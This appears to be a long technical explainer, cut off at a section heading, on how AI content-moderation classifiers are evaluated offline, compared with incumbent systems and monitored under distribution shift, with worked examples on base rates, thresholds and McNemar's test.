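# AI content moderation in production: offline tests, comparison with existing systems, and monitoring on live traffic

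## How a moderation model's score becomes an action against a user

Content moderation means finding material on an online service that breaks the law or the service's own rules, then removing it, hiding it or penalising the account behind it. People cannot read everything posted on a large service, so these services rely on moderation models, which are machine-learning systems that score how likely a post, request or account is to violate a written policy. According to *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by the British communications regulator Ofcom, automated flagging was the first to detect 93.7% of the videos that YouTube removed in early 2023. Companies that run AI assistants screen users' requests with similar classifiers and usually block the requests that are flagged.

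A threshold turns a moderation model's score into a flag, and a rule picks the action, such as deleting a post or banning an account. A person may review the case, and the user may appeal. Each step can introduce or correct errors, so it is hard to infer what happens to users from the model's accuracy alone.

### One post from upload to appeal

Suppose a football fan comments under a match report that somebody should break the referee's legs. The service forbids incitement to violence but allows venting, and the comment could be either.

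Ofcom compiled a simplified account of what happens next from two years of discussions with six providers, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. An automated system first compares the upload with databases of known violating material, often using hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of an image or video, and blocks publication if it finds a match. The referee comment is new, so it matches nothing and goes live, and a classifier scores it within seconds. If the score is high enough, some services delete the comment immediately, as is common for spam. Otherwise it joins a queue for human review, often still visible and perhaps with reduced reach. Reports from other users can also put it in that queue.

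*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022 and the classifier that helped enforce the policy on violence and incitement. The classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1, and Facebook acted at two thresholds. Above the lower one, it hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above the higher one, it deleted the comment and warned the author. An author with one other recent violation also lost the right to post for a day, so identical comments with the same score could lead to different penalties. Facebook could also remove a comment that scored below both thresholds if a user reported it, and other systems could exempt a comment that scored above them.

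In *SafeChat*, a conference talk about the delivery company DoorDash, Bruna Pereira describes a longer series of escalating actions. Customers and couriers exchange over 4 million chat messages a day. A small in-house classifier clears more than 90% of them as obviously safe. Messages with an unsafe score above 0.5 go to a large language model, which is slower and more expensive and scores threat, profanity and sexual content separately. DoorDash censors a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, but blocks an insult outright. For a threat, it also offers the recipient a free cancellation, and in the worst cases it cancels the order itself and warns the sender. DoorDash could not vary its response this way with a yes-or-no verdict, which is why Pereira tells engineers that a score gives them more control than a Boolean.

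If the referee comment goes to a person, it joins a queue. Meta orders its queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the item is spreading and how likely it is to violate the rules. Reviewers' limited time acts as another threshold, because a comment that ranks too low goes unread even if its score is high. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates such a queue for tweets. Moderators read only the top-ranked tweets, and the number of moderators and their speed determine how many they can read.

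A user whose comment is removed can usually appeal. Ofcom set out what should follow a successful appeal in a draft code of practice from June 2026, marked as not yet in force. A provider that reverses a finding of illegality should, as far as it can, return the user and the content to the position they would have been in without that finding. It should also take steps to keep its automated tools from removing the same content again. A restored comment still has the score that led to its deletion, so without an exemption the next scan could delete it again. Under the draft, providers deciding which appeals to hear first should consider how serious the action was, how prone the detection technology is to false positives, and how often they have got similar judgements wrong in the past.

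### The basic measures

The model can flag the referee comment or leave it alone, and either decision can be right or wrong, depending on whether the comment violates the policy or is only bad-tempered. Counting these four outcomes over many posts gives the standard measures.

Recall is the share of violating items that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-violating items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate, and the flag rate is the share of all traffic that the model flags. Platforms report prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, but in the worked example below it means the share of items that violate.

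A moderation service can have high precision but low recall, and measuring each takes a different sample. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports an outside evaluation of the labels that the social network Bluesky attaches to harmful posts. To measure precision, the researchers had people judge a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled, and found 83.7% of them harmful. To measure recall, they drew a random sample of all posts and found that Bluesky had labelled only 22.2% of those that most annotators considered unsafe. Checking only labelled posts would not have revealed this low recall. Part of the gap between the two figures may reflect annotators whose idea of "unsafe" is broader than Bluesky's rules.

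The same measures apply to the incumbent, the system that makes the decisions now, which may be a model, a set of rules, human reviewers or a mixture. A candidate is a new model that a team proposes to use in place of the incumbent or alongside it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) commits the company to moving to AI-first enforcement only where the new technology has consistently beaten its existing systems in all its tests. That is a more useful standard than a fixed accuracy figure, because users will experience the difference between the two systems. It also requires measuring the incumbent, including the errors that its reviewers and appeals already correct.

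### Why rare violations lower precision

A hypothetical model has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A team tests it on 10,000 labelled items, half of them violating, and then runs it on a million live items, of which 1,000 violate.

| | Test set | Live traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| All items | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violating items | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 4,750 | 950 |
| Missed violations | 250 | 50 |
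| Wrong flags | 50 | 9,990 |
| Flag rate | 48% | 1.1% |
| Precision | 99% | 8.7% |

The model distinguishes violating items from innocent ones equally well in both columns, but the number of innocent items differs. It wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 50 out of 5,000 in one column and 9,990 out of 999,000 on live traffic. As a result, more than nine in ten flags on live traffic are wrong. If each flag led straight to a deletion, the service would delete about ten innocent posts for every violating one.

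The general formula is

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times more likely the model is to flag a violating item than an innocent one, and here it is 95. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates the ratio a classifier needs when its target is rare. The paper is about predicting violent re-arrest, but the algebra is the same. At a prevalence of 1%, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be right. At the 0.1% prevalence of the live example, it must be at least 999 for half to be right and 8,991 for nine in ten. With recall held at 95%, a ratio of 8,991 allows about one wrong flag per 9,500 innocent items. The test set in the table has only 5,000 innocent items, too few to confirm such a rate.

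A prevalence of about one in a thousand is realistic for some policies. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%. That figure is a share of views, measured after Facebook has removed a good deal of violating content, so the share of violating items among new uploads could well be higher. On DoorDash, a small single-digit percentage of messages were unsafe, so low prevalence is a much milder problem there. Outsiders often cannot calculate precision from a published recall and false positive rate, because they don't know the prevalence. Pinterest, for example, keeps its absolute prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes.

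### Matching the threshold to the action

A team can increase precision by raising the threshold. The next table continues the example of a million live items with 1,000 violations. The figures in the middle and bottom rows are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Missed violations | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
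| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| High | 50% | 0.005% | 500 | 50 | 91% |

At the high threshold, the model wrongly flags 9,940 fewer posts than at the low one but misses 450 more violating posts. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what action follows a flag.

Let p be the probability that an item violates policy, and suppose that a wrongful action does c times as much damage as a missed violation. Acting is then worthwhile when p is greater than c ÷ (c + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, p must exceed 50%. Sending the referee comment to a reviewer takes about a minute of paid time. If that is a nineteenth as bad as leaving a real threat up, p only has to exceed 5%. A banned user can lose their contacts, their archive and sometimes their income. If a wrongful ban is nineteen times as bad as a miss, p must exceed 95%, and even the high threshold in the table falls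 short of that.

A wrong flag from DoorDash's first classifier only leads to one call to a language model, so the company can tolerate many wrong flags at this stage.

The rule that turns a score into an action requires true probabilities, which raw scores often aren't. If a score of 0.9 was accurate on data where half the items violated policy, an item with that score was nine times as likely to violate policy as not. In traffic where one item in a thousand violates policy, the same evidence gives a probability of under 1%. Teams therefore have to set thresholds using live data.

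Bans also need more caution because errors add up over an account's life. If errors are independent, someone who posts 500 harmless items a year under a model with a 1% false positive rate has a 99% chance of at least one wrong flag that year. At the high threshold, the chance is about 2.5%. Real errors are not independent, which is a problem for systems that ban people after several strikes. In the hate-speech study, offensive language that targeted no protected group was the largest source of false positives among the top-scoring tweets, accounting for 38% of them on average across languages. A person who habitually swears can therefore collect several strikes because the model repeats the same mistake.

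Companies and regulators treat severe actions differently from milder ones. At Meta, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Under Ofcom's draft code, providers balance precision and recall when they configure image matching, and they review that balance at least every six months. For intimate images shared without consent, they send the first match against an unverified hash to review, and the amount of human checking depends partly on how a wrong decision would affect the person who posted the image.

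In Britain, a model's score is likely to have more serious consequences for users. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), a statement of 16 November, recommends that certain services ban users who share child sexual abuse content, and that they use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images. Both measures still have to pass through Parliament. A match to a verified hash links an upload to an image that an expert has already examined. No expert has examined a new image that a classifier flags, so a ban that starts from the classifier's score needs stronger confirmation before it takes effect.

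In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content, and called this a trade-off (quoted in Truth on the Market, 2025). Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, excluding large spam attacks, may have been mistakes. It then raised its thresholds, added layers of review in some cases and switched off the systems that erred most. Meta reported that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

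Those numbers fit the expected tradeoff, and the downside looks modest. But Meta changed several things at once, so the numbers don't show how much of the effect came from the thresholds. Meta also removed less content that quarter, which would reduce the number of wrongful removals even if precision stayed the same.

How many wrongful removals to tolerate is a legal and political question as well as a technical one. SCL's legal commentary *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* argues that it does not take many false positives to interfere disproportionately with freedom of expression. Even the high threshold in the table, which produces only 50 wrong flags per million items, would produce 50,000 a day on a service that handles a billion items daily.

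Teams usually evaluate a new model in stages, in order of increasing risk to users. They start with offline tests on labelled items and a side-by-side comparison with the existing system. Next comes shadow deployment, in which the model scores live traffic but nobody acts on its decisions. Sometimes teams then run a randomised experiment in which they act on the decisions for a share of users. After the model replaces the existing system, evidence comes from random samples of daily traffic, from published error rates and appeals, and from reports of failures such as Discord's faulty bans.

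## Why results on a test set change on live traffic

A test set is a fixed collection of items with labels that a team treats as correct. Recall and precision measured on it describe live traffic only if the test set resembles live traffic in the ways that affect those measures. In the notation used here, x is the model's input for an item, y is whether the item violates policy, p is a probability in the test set, and q is a probability on live traffic. The probability of a given input and label occurring together in the test set can be written as p(y) × p(x | y) or as p(x) × p(y | x), and the same holds for live traffic with q in place of p. Much of the theory concerns which of these factors change between the test set and live traffic and which stay the same.

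| Cause | What differs on live traffic | Recall and false positive rate | Correction without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The share of violations | Unchanged | Yes, from the flag rate |
| Covariate shift | The mix of content | Usually change | Only if the test set covers the live content |
| Concept drift | The policy, or what words mean | Usually change | No |
| Adaptation by users | Content, in response to the model | Recall usually falls | No |
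| Missing context | The situations behind identical items | Change with the mix of situations | No |
| Labeller disagreement | The labels, not the items | Only the measured values change | No |

### More violations of the same kind

Suppose a spam gang triples its output without rewording its messages. The share of violating items, q(y), rises, but spam and innocent posts each look the same as before, so q(x | y) = p(x | y). Statisticians call this label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that it does not change recall or the false positive rate, because a fixed model's output depends only on x, and the distribution of x within each class is unchanged. Precision and the flag rate do change, following the base-rate arithmetic in the previous section.

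This also lets a team estimate the new share of violations without labelling anything. The flag rate equals recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence), where prevalence means the share of items that violate. Rearranged, that gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

If a model had 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate in testing and flags 0.5% of today's traffic, then about 0.5% of items violate policy and about 80% of the flags are right. Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of categories by inverting a matrix of the model's errors, and they show that the estimate converges on the true value as the samples grow. Their method assumes that the shift is a pure label shift, that every category in live traffic also occurs in the original labelled data, and that the model's outputs differ enough between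 categories for the matrix to be invertible. With two categories, the last condition only requires recall to differ from the false positive rate.

When violations are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the false positive rate in the example were 0.3%, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of 0.25% and a precision of 40%. A test set with 1,000 innocent items is too small to tell the two rates apart.

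### Different content under the same rules

During a World Cup, far more people write that their team will murder the opposition. The policy and the meaning of each comment stay the same, so q(y | x) = p(y | x), but q(x) ≠ p(x). This is covariate shift, and it can change both recall and the false positive rate, because each is an average over many kinds of content.

Suppose the model wrongly flags 5% of innocent comments about football and 0.1% of other innocent comments. If football comments make up 1% of the innocent comments in the test set, the overall false positive rate is about 0.15%. If their share rises to 10% in live traffic during a tournament, the rate rises to 0.59%, about four times as high.

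A team can correct for this by weighting each test item by q(x) ÷ p(x), which is how common such content is in live traffic divided by how common it is in the test set. Football comments would then count ten times as much. For this to work, the test set must contain some football comments, and the team must be able to estimate the ratio. Estimating it is hard for free text because almost no two items are the same.

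### New rules and new meanings

In concept drift, q(y | x) changes, so an item that was acceptable becomes a violation or the reverse. The simplest cause is a new policy. For example, suppose a platform has 1,000 violating posts a day and its model catches 800 of them. The platform then bans a type of insult that it used to allow, which adds 500 violating posts a day, of which the model already flags 25. Recall drops from 80% to 55%. The posts, the model's scores and the flag rate are the same as the day before, so an automatic alarm on any of them would not go off.

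A model that takes the policy as input along with the item might avoid this. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *PolicyShiftGuard*, using 265 images and 28 policies. For example, a medical education policy might permit a nude image that a family-safe policy blocks. They scored models on F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, and on a policy shift score, which gives credit only for correctly handling an image whose verdict changes between policies. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, had an F1 of 61 out of 100 but a policy shift score of 2.4, so a model can have a respectable F1 while barely using the policy. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the best model they had not trained themselves, scored 71 and 51. Their own 7-billion-parameter model reached 77 and 72, but its accuracy fell from 86% on familiar types of policy to 70% on new ones, where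 people reached 90%.

The meanings of words also change over time. In Britain, for example, "gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found that the performance of hate speech classifiers drops sharply on text from a period far from that of their training data.

Such drops are easy to misread when the share of hateful posts also changes. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best, GPT-4o, fell from an F1 of 0.76 on hateful posts in the first year to 0.60 in the last. Over the same period, hateful posts went from about half the sample to about 30%. These shares are estimates from one small model's score on non-hateful posts, which depends almost entirely on how common those posts were because the model called practically nothing hateful.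 Combined with these shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply a recall of roughly 80% in both years and a false positive rate that rose from about 30% to 36%, so most of its drop in F1 came from the lower share of hateful posts (label shift).

Di Bonaventura and colleagues' other experiment isolates language change better. They took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recently coined word of the same meaning. The correct verdict should not change, but 6 of the 20 models gave different verdicts for the two versions in more than 10% of the pairs. The researchers also compared how the models ranked on four standard hate speech benchmarks and on the two time-sensitive tests. The correlations were mostly negative, but every 90% confidence interval included zero. A team can't assume that the top model on an old benchmark will perform best on new language, though the data don't show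 that it will perform worse.

### Telling the causes apart without labels

A model with 80% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate screens a million items, of which 10,000 violate policy. It flags about 10,000 items with a precision of about 80%. One week, the number of flags doubles. The same increase could mean that precision has risen to 90%, if people are posting more of the usual violations, or fallen to 40%, if the extra flags come from a craze for violent-sounding jokes.

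More unlabelled data does not solve this problem. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that we cannot determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on live traffic even if we have complete knowledge of the test data and know how common every kind of live content is. We also need assumptions about the shift that are strong enough to fix q(y | x), the probability of each label for a given piece of live content. They construct a case in which label shift and covariate shift produce identical live content but different error rates, so any method that estimates the error rate correctly under one shift will get it wrong under the other.

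The paper also proposes a practical method for estimating a model's error rate on live traffic. The method finds the confidence level below which the share of test items equals the model's error rate on the test set, then uses the share of live items below that level as the estimate. Across image and text benchmarks, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The paper also proves that the method must fail on some shifts. In moderation, it would likely fail when users start using "gammon" as an insult and the classifier remains confident that it means ham.

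A change in results on live traffic rarely has a single cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a change in the population and a fault in the data pipeline can happen together, and that a method that models only one of them can misestimate performance. *DriftGuard* (2026) adds that coded abuse of one group can increase while the overall distribution of text hardly changes. Monitoring without labels can miss such an increase, but it is still useful as a signal that some traffic should be labelled.

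### Users who adapt to enforcement

The shifts described so far would happen whichever model was running, but users also respond to the model itself, so q depends on which model is in use. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game in which the platform sets a filter and users then choose what to post. Each user has an honest opinion and gains by exaggerating it in the direction of a popular trend, if the post passes the filter. Exaggerating also reduces the user's payoff by an amount that grows with the square of the distance between the post and the honest opinion.

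Suppose each post has a single score, and the filter removes anything above 0.8. A user whose honest post would score 0.5 wants to sharpen it to 1.0 but stops at 0.8 to avoid removal. A user whose honest post would score above 0.8 either tones it down to 0.8 or accepts removal. Posts therefore cluster at 0.8, the highest score the filter allows.

Ahmadi and colleagues count this as a benefit because the filter restrains exaggeration. Their model contains no true labels, however, so it can't measure recall. Recall matters to a moderation team because a user can write "k1ll" instead of "kill", which lowers a threat's score without making it less harmful. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that such games are a special case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it predicts. They also gave conditions under which repeated retraining overcomes the feedback, as *Federated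 Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) recounts.

A candidate model's test set contains the tricks that users learned to evade the existing model. Users have not yet had a reason to evade the candidate, so its offline recall may match its recall on live traffic at launch but be too high a month later, once users have learned to evade the new model.

### Missing context and disagreement among labellers

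"Go on, do it" is encouragement under a post about running a marathon but may be incitement under a post about suicide. A model that sees only the reply must give both the same score. In symbols, q(y | x) is the average of q(y | x, c) over the contexts c in which x appears. If more people start posting about suicide, the same reply becomes more dangerous on average. This looks like concept drift, even though neither the policy nor the language has changed.

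Labellers often lack the context too. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes an experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues on 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Showing annotators the page title and the previous comment changed 5% of the labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. The effect of context can vary by target group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), added context reduced disagreement over posts about Asian and Black people and increased it for posts about every other group studied.

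In the outside audit of Bluesky, annotators who saw each post in isolation agreed with 90.9% of Bluesky's labels on original posts but only 71.5% on replies. Much of the gap comes from the kind of label, because replies attract the label "rude", on which agreement was only 51%. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* suggests missing context as a reason, but for "intolerant" and "threat", annotators agreed with Bluesky slightly more often on replies than on original posts.

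Disagreement between labellers can make test results less accurate even when the model and the traffic stay the same, because some recorded labels differ from the true label y. The error is larger when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items truly violate policy, and labellers find all of them but also mark 1% of the innocent items as violating. The test set then has 199 "violations". A perfect model would flag only the 100 real ones, so its measured recall would be about 50%. If a team that makes fewer labelling mistakes relabels the set next year, measured recall will rise even if the model hasn't changed.

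### ModerationBench

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, published a benchmark in September 2026 that makes several of these effects visible. ModerationBench consists of 4,000 posts from Bluesky in four samples of 1,000:

- Random posts come from the whole public stream, in equal numbers for each month from March to December 2025.
- Moderated posts carry one of Bluesky's labels, balanced across nine kinds of harm.
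- Near-moderated posts have no label but resemble the moderated ones. For each moderated post, a program searched 40 million others for the most similar unlabelled post.
- Safe posts come from verified accounts of organisations such as news media, universities and governments.

Two of the researchers labelled every post against Bluesky's definitions after a pilot on 100 posts, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They judged each post without seeing the conversation around it. Their agreement was high by the usual standard, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, when violations are rare, doubtful cases can outnumber them. The researchers initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts and finally judged only 27 unsafe.

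The researchers then asked general-purpose models that read text and images to moderate the posts. In the instruction-driven condition, the prompt contained Bluesky's policy. Versions ranged from 242 words of label definitions to about 3,000 words with principles and detailed rules. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers drafted some of the detail from other documents with the help of an AI model. In the example-driven condition, the prompt contained the label definitions and ten past decisions for each label. They chose these decisions at random, for being typical of the label, or for resembling the post under review.

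On random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with an F1 of 0.60 when given the full policy and 0.59 when given typical examples. With the full policy, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.41. Examples that resembled the post under review worked badly, with an average false positive rate of 29% across ten models, compared with 14% for typical examples.

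Bluesky's own system had an F1 score of 0.22, which the paper says the best model nearly tripled. The published recall figures all fit a count of 24 violating posts, of which Bluesky had caught three. But the paper also reports that Bluesky had flagged six of the 1,000 random posts, and in the companion audit Bluesky caught six out of 27, which would make its F1 0.36. Gemini's recall of 67% would be 16 posts out of 24, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 82%. Gemini probably finds more violating posts than Bluesky, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

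Gemini's results on the three samples that contain violations also test the theory. The last column follows from the others.

| Sample | Share unsafe | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 2.7% | 67% | 55% | about 1% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 87% | 80% | about 12% |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 97% | 88% | about 67% |

The false positive rate rises from one in a hundred to two in three, so the samples differ by more than label shift. With label shift alone, recall and the false positive rate would stay constant, and precision on near-moderated posts would be 96%. The non-violating posts in the moderated sample are unusually hard because Bluesky had labelled them before people cleared them. By contrast, none of the four leading models flagged any safe posts with the full policy, which mostly shows that posts from press offices are easy to moderate. A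 false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the non-violating items used to measure it.

People judged 34.6% of the benchmark's near-moderated posts unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled none of them. This proves that the platform misses recognisable violations, but the rate doesn't apply to Bluesky as a whole, because the search deliberately looked where violations were likely. The figure for random posts was 2.7%. A similar search in the companion audit, limited to single-image posts and the automated labels, found 36 missed violations among 336 posts, or 11%. In 22 of the 36, the image classifier's score fell somewhat short of Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had detected something that none of Bluesky's rules acted on.

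Giving models the full policy helps only some of them. For the general-purpose models, the detailed rules roughly halved the flag rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to screen requests to AI assistants, scored 0.14 on random posts under its own policy and 0.24 under Bluesky's. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model that the researchers used as its baseline, scored 0.44 with the same Bluesky text. Training on one fixed policy evidently made Llama Guard hard to adapt to another. Shieldstral, a safety model built to accept any policy, caught 96% of violations but flagged 34% of random posts.

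### Finding rare cases in production data

OpenAI found early on that public test data differed from live traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the moderation classifier it offers to developers. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% were hateful threats, so finding 100 hateful threats by random sampling would mean labelling almost 600,000 prompts.

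They addressed this with active learning, which uses the current model's scores to help choose what people label next. They drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information, and scored each item with the latest model. They then picked some items at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. After people labelled these items, they trained a new model and repeated the process.

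An experiment to measure the benefit of active learning started with 6,000 public examples and ran for three rounds, each of which involved scoring 500,000 production items and labelling about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the items that active learning chose were undesirable in some way, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. For each of the eight categories, the share of undesirable items was 10 to 22 times as high as in the random sample.

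Markov and colleagues found that adding production data to the training set greatly improved their classifier's performance on live traffic. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model. With public and synthetic training data, the classifier scored 0.09 on self-harm and 0.55 on hateful content. After they added 60,000 labelled production items, it scored 0.62 and 0.84 respectively. The public examples were mostly short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, whereas OpenAI's users sent much longer prompts. One early model treated the "#" sign as a mark of hate, probably because so many of its hateful examples were tweets.

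Active learning selects useful training examples, but that selection makes the data biased as a test set. If 40% of the items in a set are violations because the model selected them, the set can't show how often the model's flags are right on live traffic or which violations it confidently misses. Markov and colleagues included some randomly chosen items in every batch, so part of their data still reflects live traffic. They also found that random checks of their labellers were uninformative, because agreement on the many harmless items hid errors on the few harmful ones. Instead, for each category, auditors reviewed ten items that labellers had marked as violating and ten that the model had scored above 50%.

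OpenAI could not publish its production test set for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders have had to test the classifier on other data. On the Reddit posts in *Hatevolution*, the classifier's F1 for hateful content did not exceed 0.13 in any year. The dataset's definition of hate differs from OpenAI's, which may explain the low scores more than the passage of time does.

Later work tries to adapt a classifier with less labelling. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small layer to a classifier without changing the classifier itself. The layer uses the classifier's internal activity to estimate the probability that each verdict contradicts the deployer's policy, then reverses the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, it recovered up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. The same estimates serve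 as an alarm for drift, which detected all ten attack campaigns in a test where each campaign used a type of harm absent from the layer's training. Garg and colleagues' proof still applies, so the alarm would miss a shift that does not change the classifier's internal activity.

### What an offline test does well

Offline tests are repeatable, unlike live traffic. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a language model that filters out false alarms about passwords and keys leaked in code. This task differs from moderating speech but involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. GitHub's engineers reran their test after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model or the surrounding software, and recorded the version of each. They made one major change at a time so they could trace any improvement or regression to its cause.

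Teams can also fill a test set with severe cases that rarely appear in random samples. A week of random samples from a small service may contain no credible death threats, but a test set can include 500, so teams can check whether a new version misses more of them than the old one. Where real cases are scarce, teams write examples or generate them, as OpenAI did for self-harm by prompting GPT-3. Recall on invented threats may differ from recall on real ones, but a sudden drop between versions is still a good reason to stop a launch.

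Offline tests let a team compare two models before either affects a user. Both models judge the same items, so differences in traffic can't explain a difference in their scores. GitHub set a minimum recall in advance, then looked for the largest reduction in false positives that kept recall at or above it. The labels had to be checked by hand, because developers dismiss alerts for many reasons, and a dismissed alert may have concerned a real password that somebody had since replaced. The final version of the filter cut false positives by 95% on the offline data. GitHub took that as a reason to start an online experiment and did not assume the filter would do as well in production.

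## Comparing a new model with the system already running

The fairest offline test of a new model against the current system is a paired comparison, in which both classify the same items. A team can run one on stored traffic.

### Counting where the two systems agree

Suppose a service stores a million posts from one day along with the current system's verdicts, then runs the new model on the same posts. The current system flagged 2,000 posts and the new model flags 2,200, with 1,500 in common. Each post goes in one of four cells of an agreement table, depending on whether both systems flagged it, only the current system did, only the new model did, or neither did. Reviewers then label a sample from each cell according to the written policy.

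Reviewers should not know which system flagged a post, or whether either did. They may hesitate to call a post a violation if they know the trusted old system passed it, and they will expect to find violations if they know a batch contains only flagged posts. Shuffling the flagged posts together with some that neither system flagged hides these clues.

Scaled up to whole cells, the labels give these counts:

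| | Posts | Violating | Not violating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 |
| Only the incumbent flags | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Only the candidate flags | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| Neither flags | 997,300 | unknown | unknown |

The existing system's 2,000 flags include 1,350 + 300 = 1,650 violations, so its precision is 82.5%. The new model's 2,200 flags include 1,350 + 490 = 1,840 violations, for a precision of 83.6%.

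Recall requires the total number of violations, but an unknown share of them is in the bottom row. Teams often report relative recall instead. They pool the violations that at least one system flagged, here 2,140, and calculate the share of the pool that each system flagged. The incumbent's relative recall is 1,650 ÷ 2,140 = 77.1%, and the candidate's is 1,840 ÷ 2,140 = 86.0%.

Both figures are higher than true recall if both systems missed some of the same violations, but the ratio between them is correct. The candidate finds 11.5% more violations than the incumbent however many they both miss, because each of these misses adds one to both denominators. Suppose reviewers check 5,000 random posts from the bottom row and find five violations. That implies about 1,000 violations that neither system caught, and true recall of about 53% for the incumbent and 59% for the candidate. Five cases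 are too few for a reliable estimate, and the candidate's recall could be anywhere from about 41% to 75%.

Sampling from each cell can mislead the team when it combines the results. Suppose reviewers label 200 posts from each of the top three cells and find 180, 120 and 140 violations. Adding up the labels for each system gives a precision of 75% for the incumbent and 80% for the candidate, a gap of five percentage points when the real gap is about one. Equal samples give too much weight to the posts on which the systems disagree, which are harder. The team has to multiply each cell's violation rate by the number of posts in that cell before adding.

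The table also shows that switching to the candidate would catch 190 more violations a day overall and add about ten wrong flags. But it would leave up 300 violating posts that the incumbent removes today, 18% of the incumbent's catch. Keeping both systems would catch those 300 as well, but would make 200 more wrong flags than the candidate alone. That may be worthwhile if a flag sends a post to a reviewer, but not if it bans the author.

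### McNemar's test

Two equally good systems will rarely catch exactly the same number of violations on a given day. McNemar's test measures whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the items that both systems got right or both got wrong, because those can't favour either one. If b is the number of items that only the candidate got right and c the number that only the incumbent got right, the test statistic is

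χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c).

McNemar's test uses the posts that only one of the two systems classified correctly. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two systems' counts of such posts, divided by their sum. If the systems are equally good, it exceeds 3.84 only about one time in twenty. Among violating posts, the candidate caught 490 that the incumbent missed, and the incumbent caught 300 that the candidate missed. The statistic is 190² ÷ 790, or about 45.7, so the candidate's higher recall is almost certainly real. Among innocent posts, the candidate wrongly flagged 210 that the incumbent passed, and the incumbent wrongly flagged 200 that the candidate passed. The statistic is 10² ÷ 410, or about 0.24, so there is no sign that the false positive rates differ.

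The comparison found no clear difference in wrong flags, but the two systems may still differ. The 95% interval for the daily change runs from about 30 fewer wrong flags to 50 more. A team considering the candidate for automatic bans would want a narrower interval.

These calculations assume that reviewers labelled every post in the cells where the systems disagree. The candidate's lead of 190 violations then has a 95% interval of plus or minus 55. If reviewers label only 200 posts from each of those cells, the interval widens to about plus or minus 72, which still leaves a clear lead.

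Near-identical posts are a bigger threat to the result. Suppose 150 of the candidate's 490 exclusive finds are copies of one spam message. McNemar's test treats them as 150 independent successes, although the candidate only had to recognise one message. Counting that message once leaves the candidate with 341 exclusive finds against the existing system's 300, and the statistic drops to 2.6, below the cut-off. Teams should group near-duplicates before running the test, even if they count every copy when estimating how much harmful content the switch would remove.

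### The selective-labels problem

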